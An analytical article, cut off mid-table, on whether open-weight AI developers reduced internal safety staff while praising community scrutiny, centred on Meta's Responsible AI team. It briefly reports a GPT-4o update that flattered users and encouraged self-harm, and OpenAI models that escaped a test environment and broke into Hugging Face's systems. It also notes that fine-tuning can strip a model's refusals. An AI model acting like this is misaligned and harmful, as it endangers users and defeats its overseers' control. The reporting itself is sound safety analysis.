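# Whether open-weight AI developers cut internal safety teams while citing community oversight

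## What the claim says and how it could be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some companies that publish such models, including Meta and the French developer Mistral, have said that outside researchers and users help make them safe. Critics suspect that this lets the companies spend less on their own safety staff. In principle, one could test this by measuring a developer's internal safety effort, meaning the staff, money and time it spends on finding and reducing harms from its models. Companies rarely publish such figures, so a test has to rely on indirect evidence, which is easy to misread.

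### Open weights and what a developer gives up

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Users of a closed model don't have its weights and can reach it only through the developer's products or interfaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a range of arrangements between full secrecy and full openness. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which fall between these extremes, because their developers published the weights but not the training data and code.

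Open weights are therefore not the same as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Without that information, outsiders working on safety can probe and retrain the finished model, but they cannot trace a flaw to the data that caused it. Mozilla put the best of these models only about four months behind the best closed ones in September 2026.

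Publishing the weights costs a developer several means of control, and the most important is recall. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it. (The GPT-4o flaw is also a reminder that outsiders find faults in closed models.)

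A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor how downloaded copies are used. When it runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded the weights can switch off any filter supplied with them and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Licence terms still apply, but they are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

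Most of what a developer can still control happens before release. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, and attack its own safeguards to see how easily they fail. Casper and colleagues cite one data-filtering method that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Thin testing before release is therefore harder to excuse than having few people policing live use, which doesn't necessarily mean the developer has cut anything, since much of that job does not exist for downloaded copies.

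### Four different jobs

News reports often speak of "the safety team" as if a company had one. Safety staff do at least four kinds of work.

Model testing means measuring what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. At Meta, specialists do this work. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) lists two teams as its authors, one for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment, and one for AI security. Safety training changes the model itself, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Misuse policy means setting and enforcing rules on what people may do with a model. Product risk review examines a particular product or feature before launch and can find problems that tests of the model alone miss.

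A closed developer has reason to do all four. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes policy writers, engineers who build detection systems, and investigators who study the worst abuses, working alongside the teams that train the model. Before Anthropic launched a tool that let its model operate a computer, staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. They built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. This work is close to product risk review, and it depended on Anthropic controlling the accounts.

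A company can cut staff from one of these jobs while adding staff to another. Meta publishes model weights and runs consumer apps, so cutting the people who review app features would be weak evidence of how thoroughly it tests a model before publishing the weights. Outsiders can also help more with some jobs than with others, since anyone with the weights can test a model but almost nobody outside a company can review a product it has not yet announced.

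### Community oversight and deployer responsibility

Community oversight and deployer responsibility are two arguments for relying on others that often appear together. Community oversight means that people who do not work for the developer find, report or repair a model's flaws. Volunteers and academics do much of this work. Deployer responsibility is the view that whoever builds a product on a model should add the moderation it needs. This work falls on businesses, which have customers and legal duties.

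*Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), an article on Hugging Face, argues for community oversight and treats participation and community-built safeguards as preconditions for trust. Yet it welcomes OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that lets developers apply their own safety policies and so serves deployers at least as much as volunteers. Mistral also conflated community oversight with deployers' own safeguards in 2023, when it released its first model without moderation and invited the community to help add guardrails.

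Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quoted, argued for deployer responsibility. He said the creator of a model, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, so regulation should fall on risky applications. A company that accepted this argument could test its models heavily or do very little, but it would not be relying on unpaid outsiders in either case.

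*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how reliance on deployers might reduce a developer's own effort. In its simplest model, a developer brings a technology to some level of safety, a deployer raises it further, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level. Each side's cost rises with the square of what it adds. As an illustration, if each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split evenly, and each side's cost equals the square of its contribution, then each side, left alone, adds 1 unit. The product ends at 2 units, and the developer's share of revenue is 4, which leaves 3 after its cost of 1.

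Now suppose a regulator requires only deployers to reach 1.8. If the developer adds nothing, the deployer must supply all 1.8 units, and it still makes a small profit. The developer collects 3.6 at no cost, so it is better off doing nothing, and the product is less safe than it would have been with no rule. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* makes a similar point about restaurants. If they alone must inspect every ingredient, their suppliers have a reason to relax their own checks.

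The result depends on its assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled several deployers competing with one another and bargaining over fees, and did not find that weak regulation backfires. The developer could still invest too little, because it did not collect the full value of the safety it added. Tsoy's developer hosts its model and recovers some of that value through access fees. A developer that gives its weights away collects no such fees, so its incentive may be weaker still, though Tsoy did not model that case. Neither analysis applies easily to community oversight. The developer in the example can stop working because the law compels the deployer to fill the gap, but no law compels volunteers to do so.

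### The claim and its rivals

The critics claim that a developer does less safety work itself because it expects outsiders to do it. This is a causal claim, and a company may praise its community and also dismiss safety staff without one having led to the other.

Published criticism is often milder than this. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, argues that open-weight developers must be as committed to making models safe as they are to releasing them. It contrasts OpenAI, which delayed gpt-oss and deliberately trained it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which soon released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. This is evidence of uneven effort, or at least uneven disclosure, but it isn't evidence that a company cut its safety team. The company may never have built one,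 which is the obvious alternative explanation if it is young.

General cost-cutting could also explain the loss of safety staff. A firm that dismisses staff in many departments will probably lose some safety staff too, whatever it thinks of outside researchers. A company may also break up a safety team and move its members to other units, as Meta did with most of its Responsible AI team in November 2023. This looks like a cut from outside, but the safety work may continue, depending on what those people do after the move.

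Automation has become a more serious alternative explanation for cuts to safety teams. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight internally. In 2025, Anthropic was already using its models to grade test responses, with human review as an additional check. Where this happens, safety staff can shrink while testing increases, so headcount alone would be a misleading measure of safety work.

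The last rival, complementarity, directly contradicts the claim. It holds that outside work leaves internal effort unchanged or increases it, for example because staff must act on reports. Open-source software offers a precedent. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es, describes how responsibility is divided at Drupal, a website-building project whose code is freely copied. Site owners answer for what they publish. But more reports mean more work for the project's own security team, which keeps each privately reported security flaw confidential while a fix is prepared, then issues an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

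### A worked example

The same outside help can lower or raise a developer's workload. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 100 units of safety work and outsiders supply 40. Each outside unit replaces some fraction of an inside unit, because outsiders duplicate one another's findings and may study problems the developer has already solved. Each outside unit may also take staff time, because someone has to reproduce the reported flaw and decide what to do about it.

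| Inside work replaced by each outside unit | Inside work needed to handle each outside unit | Inside work the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 − 20 + 10 = 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 100 − 4 + 10 = 106 |

Outside help reduces the developer's workload only when each unit of help replaces more internal work than it creates. In the bottom row, it creates more than it replaces, so a developer that takes outside reports seriously needs more staff than one with no community.

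The table shows how much inside work a developer needs, which may differ from how much it funds. A company that expects every outside unit to replace a full inside unit, with no extra work to handle it, would budget for 60 units. If the middle row describes its actual situation, it needs 90, and 30 units of work go undone. Critics fear this kind of error more than the modest saving in the top row, which would be a reasonable division of labour.

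Nobody has measured these fractions well enough to fill in the table for a real company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that wider access makes people more likely to discover harmful flaws, without guaranteeing that they will. The starting figure of 100 may also change, because openness creates additional work, such as testing how a model behaves after someone has tampered with it.

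### Five tests

The claim needs support from the first three tests below. The last two help to separate it from its rivals.

1. Did the company offer outsiders as a replacement? Praise for outside scrutiny is cheap and common. The telling statement is one that links outside work to something the company will not do itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls open release "part of how safety work advances across the field", but it also reports additional safety training for the model. That presents outsiders as an addition.

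2. Did the cut follow reliance on them? A reduction that came before the company had a community to rely on cannot have resulted from that reliance. The jobs should match too. If outsiders were testing models and the company dismissed its product reviewers, the outsiders replaced nobody.

3. Was capacity lost or moved? After a dispersal the question is whether the same people still do safety work, with enough time and authority to affect a launch. A company can lose capacity without dismissing anyone, simply by giving its safety staff other duties.

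4. Did closed developers avoid similar cuts? If they made the same cuts in the same period, a shared cause such as cost pressure or automation becomes more likely. The comparison is imperfect, since closed developers use outsiders as well. Anthropic, for one, consults outside specialists and pays people who find holes in its defences.

5. Did effort rise when a model was kept closed? Comparing models from one company removes many differences between firms, and Meta is the natural case because, as Fortune (2026) reported, it has mixed open and proprietary releases over the past year. The early signs conflict. Meta announced stricter safeguards and new public safety reports alongside Muse Spark, which it first released as a closed model in April 2026, and that fits the critics' claim. Six months later it gave the open version extra safety training precisely because the weights would be public,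 which points the other way. The choice to stay closed may itself depend on risk: Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta was keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for reasons of security and performance. A more capable model would call for more testing whether or not Meta published its weights, so a rise in effort counts for the claim only if the models are of similar ability.

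## What the companies said about outside scrutiny

Companies that release open weights have made four kinds of statement about who keeps their models safe. Some present outsiders' work as a replacement for the company's own safety work, and some present it as an addition. Others hold deployers responsible, and a few make no claim about outsiders. Only the first kind directly supports the critics. Meta has mostly described outside work as an addition. Mistral came closer to describing it as a replacement when it released its first model, but the company was only months old and had few safety staff to cut. None of the statements below gives outside help as a reason for cutting safety staff.

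### Meta

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of models free for research and commercial use. In the announcement, Meta (2023) argued that open release was safer because developers and researchers could stress test the models, "identifying and solving problems fast, as a community". It added that by seeing how others used the models, "our own teams can learn from them, improve those tools, and fix vulnerabilities". On this account, Meta would still need its own employees to fix at least some of the problems that outsiders found.

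Meta also said that before the release, its staff and outside testers it had commissioned attacked the fine-tuned versions of the model, and that it used the results to train those versions further. In Axios' *Meta's double-headed Llama* (2023), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said tests on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had turned up only "very marginal" issues, and that Meta would submit its models to the DefCon hacking conference for further testing. He also accepted that safety sometimes requires a closed model.

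Other launch material was vaguer. ZDNET's *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (2023) quoted Meta's researchers as saying that collaboration "will make these models better and safer". Meta (2023) also published a statement of support, signed by executives and academics from outside the company, that credited openness with bringing "visibility, scrutiny and trust". Neither remark implies a safety team of any particular size.

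In early 2024 NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, asked the public about the risks and benefits of open weights. It received 332 written comments, including one from Meta (2024) that ran to more than 45 pages. That July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for open models in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models should cause less unintentional harm because people can scrutinise them widely. He relied mainly on large institutions, which have more computing power, to keep smaller bad actors from deliberately misusing the models. He also described Meta's own testing and red teaming before release, and presented testing by anyone else as an addition to that work.

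A year later, in his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI more capable than people would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not appeal to outside scrutiny. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might release less. If anything, the letter implies more internal work, since someone at Meta has to judge which models are too dangerous to publish.

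Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026, when Meta resumed open releases. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that open-source systems have proved more secure "because more people can identify vulnerabilities", harden the systems and upgrade to safer versions. But he now based most of his case for safety on a balance of power. He argued that if only one person had an AI expert at breaking into computers, everyone else would be in danger, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their own systems.

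The argument from scrutiny implies that safety work is useful and that outsiders can help with it, whereas the argument from balance of power makes some of that work look harmful. Zuckerberg warned in the same essay that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralisation, and training a model to refuse requests is one such restriction. A company that believed this might do less safety training without expecting volunteers to do any, which would reduce internal safety effort but would not be substitution.

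Meta did not present the August essay as a reason to do less safety work. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board would gain the power to approve safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them. In a September post on X, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab is responsible for training its models safely, and that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. He said Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's most advanced models, already brought in independent evaluators in several areas because this "helps produce better work". Of all Meta's statements, this is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that outside scrutiny was replacing internal safety work, though Zuckerberg was also arguing that labs could be trusted to set their own pace.

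The September post also concerns a different group of outsiders: evaluators whom a company engages, rather than the community that gets involved after the weights are public. These evaluators can start before release, and if the company pays them, the cost is part of its internal safety effort. A developer that replaced ten employees with an equally expensive contract would have a smaller safety team but would spend just as much.

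### Mistral

Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 as a torrent, a file that many computers share directly, so no single host could delete it. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reported that Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, and the outlet's reporters found the model would readily explain how to commit violent crimes, though it refused some similar requests. Röttger objected that Mistral had not mentioned safety at all. He said the company had either run no safety tests or chosen not to publish them.

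After Röttger posted examples of the model's answers, Mistral added a statement to the release page. The company described the version trained to follow instructions as a "quick demonstration" that "does not have any moderation mechanism". It said it looked forward to "engaging with the community on ways to make the model finely respect guardrails", so that people could use it where they needed moderated output.

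This is an appeal to community oversight, because Mistral was asking for help with the model itself rather than telling each customer to install a filter. Deployers would still benefit from the result. Mistral also came closer than Meta did to offering outside help as a replacement for internal safety work, because it named a safeguard it had not built and invited outsiders to help build it. But "engaging with" a community suggests joint work, and Mistral did not say that it would leave the job to others.

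Mistral explained the missing safeguard only after an outsider pointed it out, which weakens the statement as evidence of a plan. The appeal to the community may have been a reply to criticism, not the reason for the original decision. Mistral had also been founded only that spring, so its staff had probably not gotten to the safeguard yet.

At launch, Mistral had made a broader claim about what outsiders could do, saying that open models would let public institutions and private companies "audit generative systems for flaws" and detect misuse. This is more realistic than relying on volunteers, because these organisations have budgets and staff, but Mistral did not say who would commission the audits or act on the findings. It also called community-backed development the surest way to fight "censorship and bias". Like Zuckerberg's later essay, that suggests a company might leave out moderation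 because it objects to it, whether or not it expects anyone else to add it.

Mistral's executives soon moved towards holding deployers responsible for safety. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should set safety rules for applications and not for the underlying models. He expected these rules to make application makers favour developers with safer models and better controls. Laufer and colleagues derived the opposite result, that a rule binding only deployers can lead the developer to do less on safety. Mensch's prediction depends on deployers being able to tell which model is safer and switch to it.

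A year later, the company was selling a tool based on the same principle. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) introduced a service that classifies harmful text and invited users to "tailor this tool to their specific applications and safety standards". The deployer decides what to block, but the developer still has to build and maintain the classifier, so even a company that assigns responsibility to deployers may need its own safety staff.

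### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

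One of their two main reasons was that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' models. A case from the same month supports this. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. This is a real benefit of open weights, but it has little bearing on safety teams, because investigating a break-in with open models is different from finding or repairing flaws in those models.

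The signatories' other reason was that open weights let a broad community examine how models behave, "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". A company's model-testing and safety-training teams do roughly the same work. No signatory promised in the letter to keep such teams or to test a model before releasing it. The signatories asked policymakers to invest in shared evaluation tools and to widen access to computing power. A reader could take the letter as support for extra scrutiny or as an excuse for less internal work.

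Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models. Microsoft later stopped accepting new names. The Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. Their absence reveals little about their views on safety, since the letter is a case for American leadership.

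Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined to sign the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and agreed with much of the letter. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

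Money may explain some of these positions. As Axios pointed out, Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic earns its revenue from access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google have a similar interest to Anthropic's and signed anyway, so revenue cannot explain everything. The letter also did not commit anyone to any spending.

What each company undertook to do itself is a better guide than its praise for outsiders.

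| Statement | Kind | What the company said it did or would do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 release, July 2023 | Outsiders add | Test before release and fix vulnerabilities |
| Zuckerberg's letter on open source, July 2024 | Outsiders add | Test and red-team before release |
| Zuckerberg's letter on superintelligence, July 2025 | No claim about outsiders | Reduce risks and choose what to release |
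| Zuckerberg's essay, August 2026 | Outsiders add | Let the board approve safety criteria, as Axios reported |
| Zuckerberg's post on X, September 2026 | Outsiders add | Train models safely and engage evaluators |
| Mistral 7B release page, September 2023 | Closest to replacement | Work with the community on guardrails |
| Mistral's moderation service, November 2024 | Deployers are responsible | Supply the classifier |
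| Industry letter, July 2026 | Outsiders add, with internal work left open | Nothing |

### What the claim would mean for staffing

Wide scrutiny could make models safer, as the signatories say, without reducing the number of safety staff a developer needs, because finding a flaw and repairing it are separate jobs.

A hypothetical developer has ten safety staff. Six search for flaws and find 60 a year in total. The other four repair 15 each per year, enough to fix all 60. The company then publishes its model's weights, and outsiders report 90 genuine flaws a year, including 40 of the 60 that its own staff find.

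The company could now dismiss its six searchers and still learn of more flaws than before. Repairing 90 flaws takes six people, so the team would shrink from ten to six, but it would miss the 20 flaws that only the staff would have found. If the company kept its searchers, it would know of 110 flaws and need eight people to repair them, for a team of fourteen. Outside scrutiny is equally useful in both cases, so whether the team shrinks or grows depends on whether the company uses it to save money or to fix more flaws.

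A company might instead make the mistake of dismissing the six searchers and keeping only its four repairers. They could still repair 60 flaws a year, but another 30 known flaws would go unrepaired each year. The company could truthfully report that its community finds more problems than its staff ever did.

Timing, which the example leaves out, strengthens the case for keeping internal staff who search for flaws. Most outsiders can examine the weights only once they are public, when the developer can no longer recall them. Zuckerberg's comparison with open-source software is weakest here. He said such software is secure partly because it is easy to upgrade, but someone who wants a model for its flaws has no reason to upgrade. If the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, are discovered only after release, it may be too late to prevent harm.

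Scrutiny also has to lead to action. Röttger found serious problems with Mistral 7B soon after its release and at no cost to Mistral, a good example of what supporters say outside scrutiny does. But the first change 404 Media could report was a new paragraph on the release page.

The companies' claim about outside scrutiny supports cuts to some kinds of safety work. Thousands of users trying to get past a model's refusals will cover more languages and odd phrasings than a small team could, so a developer might reasonably move people from finding these failures to fixing them. That argument doesn't apply to product risk review or to misuse policy on the developer's own services, because outsiders can do little of either job.

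### Stated reasons and actual causes

A public statement shows how a company justified a policy, which may differ from why the company adopted it. Meta wrote its Llama 2 announcement to attract developers, and the industry letter was an attempt to influence US policy, so neither purpose required discussing staffing.

A company that relied on outsiders to save money would have good reason not to say so, since admitting it would invite criticism and perhaps lawsuits. The lack of a public statement linking outside help to cuts is therefore only weak evidence against the critics. Internal budgets, memos, and accounts from people who worked on the teams would be better evidence.

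Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* that most of the teams Meta had dedicated to responsible technology were no longer there. He blamed "an endless drive toward greater efficiency" and pointed to a March 2023 memo in which Zuckerberg asked groups outside engineering to become leaner. He criticised Meta's open models elsewhere in the article, but he did not suggest that the company had cut these teams because outsiders would do their work. His evidence is limited because he left Meta in March 2025 and his own team dealt with users' civil rights, which is closer to product risk review than to model testing. He also expected Meta to reply that people elsewhere in the company were still doing the work.

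## Meta's Responsible AI team, 2020 to 2023

Meta's Responsible AI team (RAI) was the company's central group for preventing harms from its AI systems. It lost staff in layoffs, and in November 2023 Meta broke it up and moved most of the remaining members to its generative AI group. By then Meta was publicly arguing that outside scrutiny made its open models safer, so the order of events fits the critics' claim. But RAI had worked mainly on fairness in Meta's own apps, work that outsiders could not take over, and Meta had begun reorganising the team before releasing the first Llama model.

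### What the team worked on

Accounts differ on when the team began. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* gives 2020, while *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* gives 2018, probably because the team grew out of an earlier lab. According to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Facebook AI director Joaquin Quiñonero Candela started the five-person Society and AI Lab in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI (RAI). Kloumann and Tannen (2021), in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, wrote that the company had created RAI "several years ago", probably counting from the earlier lab, which Kloumann had helped to found.

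Early members hoped the lab would become a central hub with the power to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. It struggled to get funding at first. According to Hao, that changed in September 2018, when Republican politicians were accusing Facebook of bias against conservatives and Zuckerberg made AI bias the group's priority. Facebook denied that it was protecting its growth or anticipating regulation, and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

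The group's main tool, Fairness Flow, let engineers check whether a model was equally accurate for different groups of people, such as speakers with different accents. In 2021 these checks were still largely optional, and no team working directly on the news feed or advertising had to run them. RAI also had no mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. Its early members had wanted this central team to have the power to stop projects, but it did not.

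In January 2023, Meta (2023) described its responsible AI work in 2022. It had prepared a set of videos for testing whether computer vision works equally well across ages and skin tones. Under a settlement with the US Department of Justice, it had begun using a system that makes the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser selected. It had also developed system cards, which explain to the public how an AI system works. RAI's director signed the update with colleagues from the legal, policy and research departments, so RAI may not have done all of this work itself.

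The update appeared a month before Llama's release and mostly concerned Meta's own apps. It also mentioned OPT-175B, an earlier language model that Meta had shared with researchers. Meta hoped that publishing details of the model would help "the broader field" make such systems safer, so it was already looking to outsiders for help with safety.

Meta (2023) linked RAI to Llama more directly in its submission to the UK government before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. It described RAI and its fundamental research lab as a "strong foundation" on which it had built when developing the Llama models. That could mean RAI staff tested the models, or only that other people used RAI's methods. Meta did not say in the submission whether any of the employees who red-teamed Llama 2 belonged to RAI.

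### The move to Social Impact

Until June 2022, RAI belonged to a central AI organisation led by Jerome Pesenti. That month Meta (2022) announced that it was distributing most of it among its product groups, because Pesenti had found that centralisation made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. The teams that improved recommendations and advertising went to product engineering, and RAI went to the Social Impact team. Pesenti left the company the same month.

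Meta's reason fits the other teams better than it fits RAI. Engineers who improve ads can work faster if they sit with the rest of the ads staff. But Meta put RAI in a different unit from the recommendation and advertising teams whose systems it was supposed to make fairer, which is odd if the aim was to bring RAI closer to the products.

Staff cuts followed the merger with Social Impact, according to Benzinga's summary of a Business Insider report. RAI had also started to focus on legal compliance. One Meta insider described the new purpose as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti thought the change was reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it.

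The shift towards compliance suggests that Meta valued the team for its compliance work. Community oversight could not have replaced this work, since volunteers cannot carry out a company's legal settlement over housing ads. Legal pressure may have protected some of RAI's jobs while other parts of its mission lost support.

IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, drawing on the same Business Insider report, said RAI had little control over its own actions. Benzinga mentioned "competing interests and competing for resources", and said some insiders were surprised at how long RAI took to publish its more than 20 system cards. These accounts are second-hand but consistent with what Hao had found two years earlier.

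### The end of Responsible Innovation

Meta had a second central team with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, which advised product teams on the harms that new features might cause. Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice president, had established it in 2018, and its work covered far more than AI. Facebook explained in 2021 that its specialists in privacy and harmful content could study their own subjects in depth, but that it also needed a team to look at "the whole picture of responsibility" early in a product's development.

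Meta disbanded the team in September 2022. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that it had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. Meta said it would reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a new job. Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical* reported that the members would continue similar work in "more issue-specific teams".

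Meta had earlier reasoned that a group of specialists does not necessarily look at the whole picture, so by that reasoning it would have lost something even if every member had stayed. Reliance on outsiders is a poor explanation for the decision, since the team reviewed features before launch and the first Llama model was still five months away. Cost-cutting is more plausible, because Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public and Zuckerberg had said in July that teams would shrink.

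### Did RAI shrink faster than the rest of Meta?

Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, about 13% of its workforce, and another 10,000 in March 2023, according to Moyo's *Meta jobs bloodbath sees 24% headcount decline* (2023). TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reports that some RAI members lost their jobs in 2023.

The only figures for RAI's size come from an October 2023 Business Insider report, as summarized by Benzinga partly with AI tools. According to that summary, the team had 30 people in 2020, nearly 40 at its peak and an estimated 25 by autumn 2023. For the whole company, Meta (2022) reported 87,314 employees at the end of September 2022, and Meta (2023) reported 66,185 a year later.

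| Group | Starting size | Size in autumn 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAI, from its peak | Nearly 40 | About 25 | About −37% |
| RAI, from 2020 | 30 | About 25 | About −17% |
| All of Meta, from September 2022 | 87,314 | 66,185 | −24% |

RAI therefore seems to have lost a larger share of its staff than Meta as a whole, but the difference is only about five people. A proportional cut of 24% would have left about 30 people on a team of 40, and RAI had about 25. Rounding in the reported figures could account for one or two of the five, and a few resignations could explain the rest.

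The periods may not match either. Benzinga does not say when RAI peaked. If that was well before September 2022, some of the team's decline came before the company-wide layoffs. Meta's headcount of 71,469 at the end of June 2023 also still included about half of the employees affected by that year's layoffs. Most of them were no longer counted by the end of September, so the September figure is better for this comparison.

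IBTimes UK repeated Business Insider's description of RAI after the layoffs as "a shell of a team". The phrase suggests a worse collapse than the headcount does, since even halving the team from its peak would have left about 20 people. Both could be accurate if the people who left were senior or had hard-to-replace skills.

Losing about 15 people from a team of 40 reduced Meta's internal safety effort, at least on fairness and transparency. But the company's general layoffs are enough to explain about two-thirds of the loss.

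### The dispersal

On 18 November 2023, Reuters (2023) reported that Meta was splitting up what remained of RAI. Most members would join the generative AI group, and some would work on AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said Meta wanted them closer to the development of core products and that those joining generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". The Hindu's *Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* noted that Meta had formed the generative AI group only that February.

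On 27 October, about three weeks before the team ceased to exist, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced that leading AI companies had published their policies ahead of the summit. Meta's submission said "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". It also said that, with thousands of open source contributors, Meta could find potential risks more quickly.

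This sequence fits the critics' claim better than anything else that happened to RAI. But in the submission, Meta presented the team and the contributors as separate strengths and never suggested that one could replace the other. Although the timing shows that Meta's statement was a poor guide to the team's future, it doesn't show why Meta broke the team up.

Cost-cutting is a weaker explanation for the dispersal than for the earlier losses. By the end of September, Meta had largely completed its planned layoffs, and its quarterly operating income had more than doubled from a year earlier, to $13.7 billion. The company expected to spend more on staff in 2024, including on new hires in priority areas. Reuters described the moves as transfers, which save little money unless people leave afterwards.

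A change of priorities is a better explanation. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* observed that the split came as Meta was investing heavily in open-source models to compete with OpenAI and Google. If priorities were the reason, Meta's open models may have contributed to the end of RAI because they needed staff, whether or not anyone at Meta thought volunteers would do the team's work.

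The analysts TechTarget interviewed suggested other reasons. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University thought RAI might not have contributed enough to revenue, or that Meta expected compliance with new laws to matter more than advice from an internal ethics team. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester pointed to Meta's "year of efficiency". None said that outside scrutiny had made the team unnecessary, but they were speculating too, since Meta had not answered TechTarget's questions.

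Meta said it was moving the staff to generative AI, which also counts against the idea that it expected outsiders to replace them. Outsiders could test Llama but not the systems that ranked posts and ads, so a company relying on them would have had most reason to take its safety staff off generative AI.

Meta's statement described its intentions on the day of the move. In it, Meta did not say how much of their time those people would spend on safety or whether they could delay a launch. "Relevant cross-Meta efforts" could mean a full-time job or an occasional meeting. The statement Reuters quoted also did not name anyone to take over the fairness work on ads and recommendations, where a gap seems more likely than in generative AI.

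There is a reasonable case for dispersal. Kashyap Kompella, head of the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers can learn from each other's methods and constraints. A safety specialist who joins a project early may prevent a problem that a central reviewer would find too late. But Kompella also thought companies needed a separate layer of oversight for risk and compliance. Mike Schroepfer, then Meta's chief technology officer, had argued something similar when he defended having a central team in an interview with Hao. He said product teams would take on more of the work as a field matured, but that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research.

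Reviewers may find it harder to oppose a product's release if they report to its manager, so independence is valuable. Product teams could already ignore RAI's tests, which limited how much independence the team had to lose. Dispersing the team also ended the chance that Meta would later give a central team real authority, which may have mattered more than the immediate loss.

### How the dates line up with Llama

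| Date | Changes to staff | Open models and tools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | RAI joins Social Impact | |
| September 2022 | Meta disbands Responsible Innovation | |
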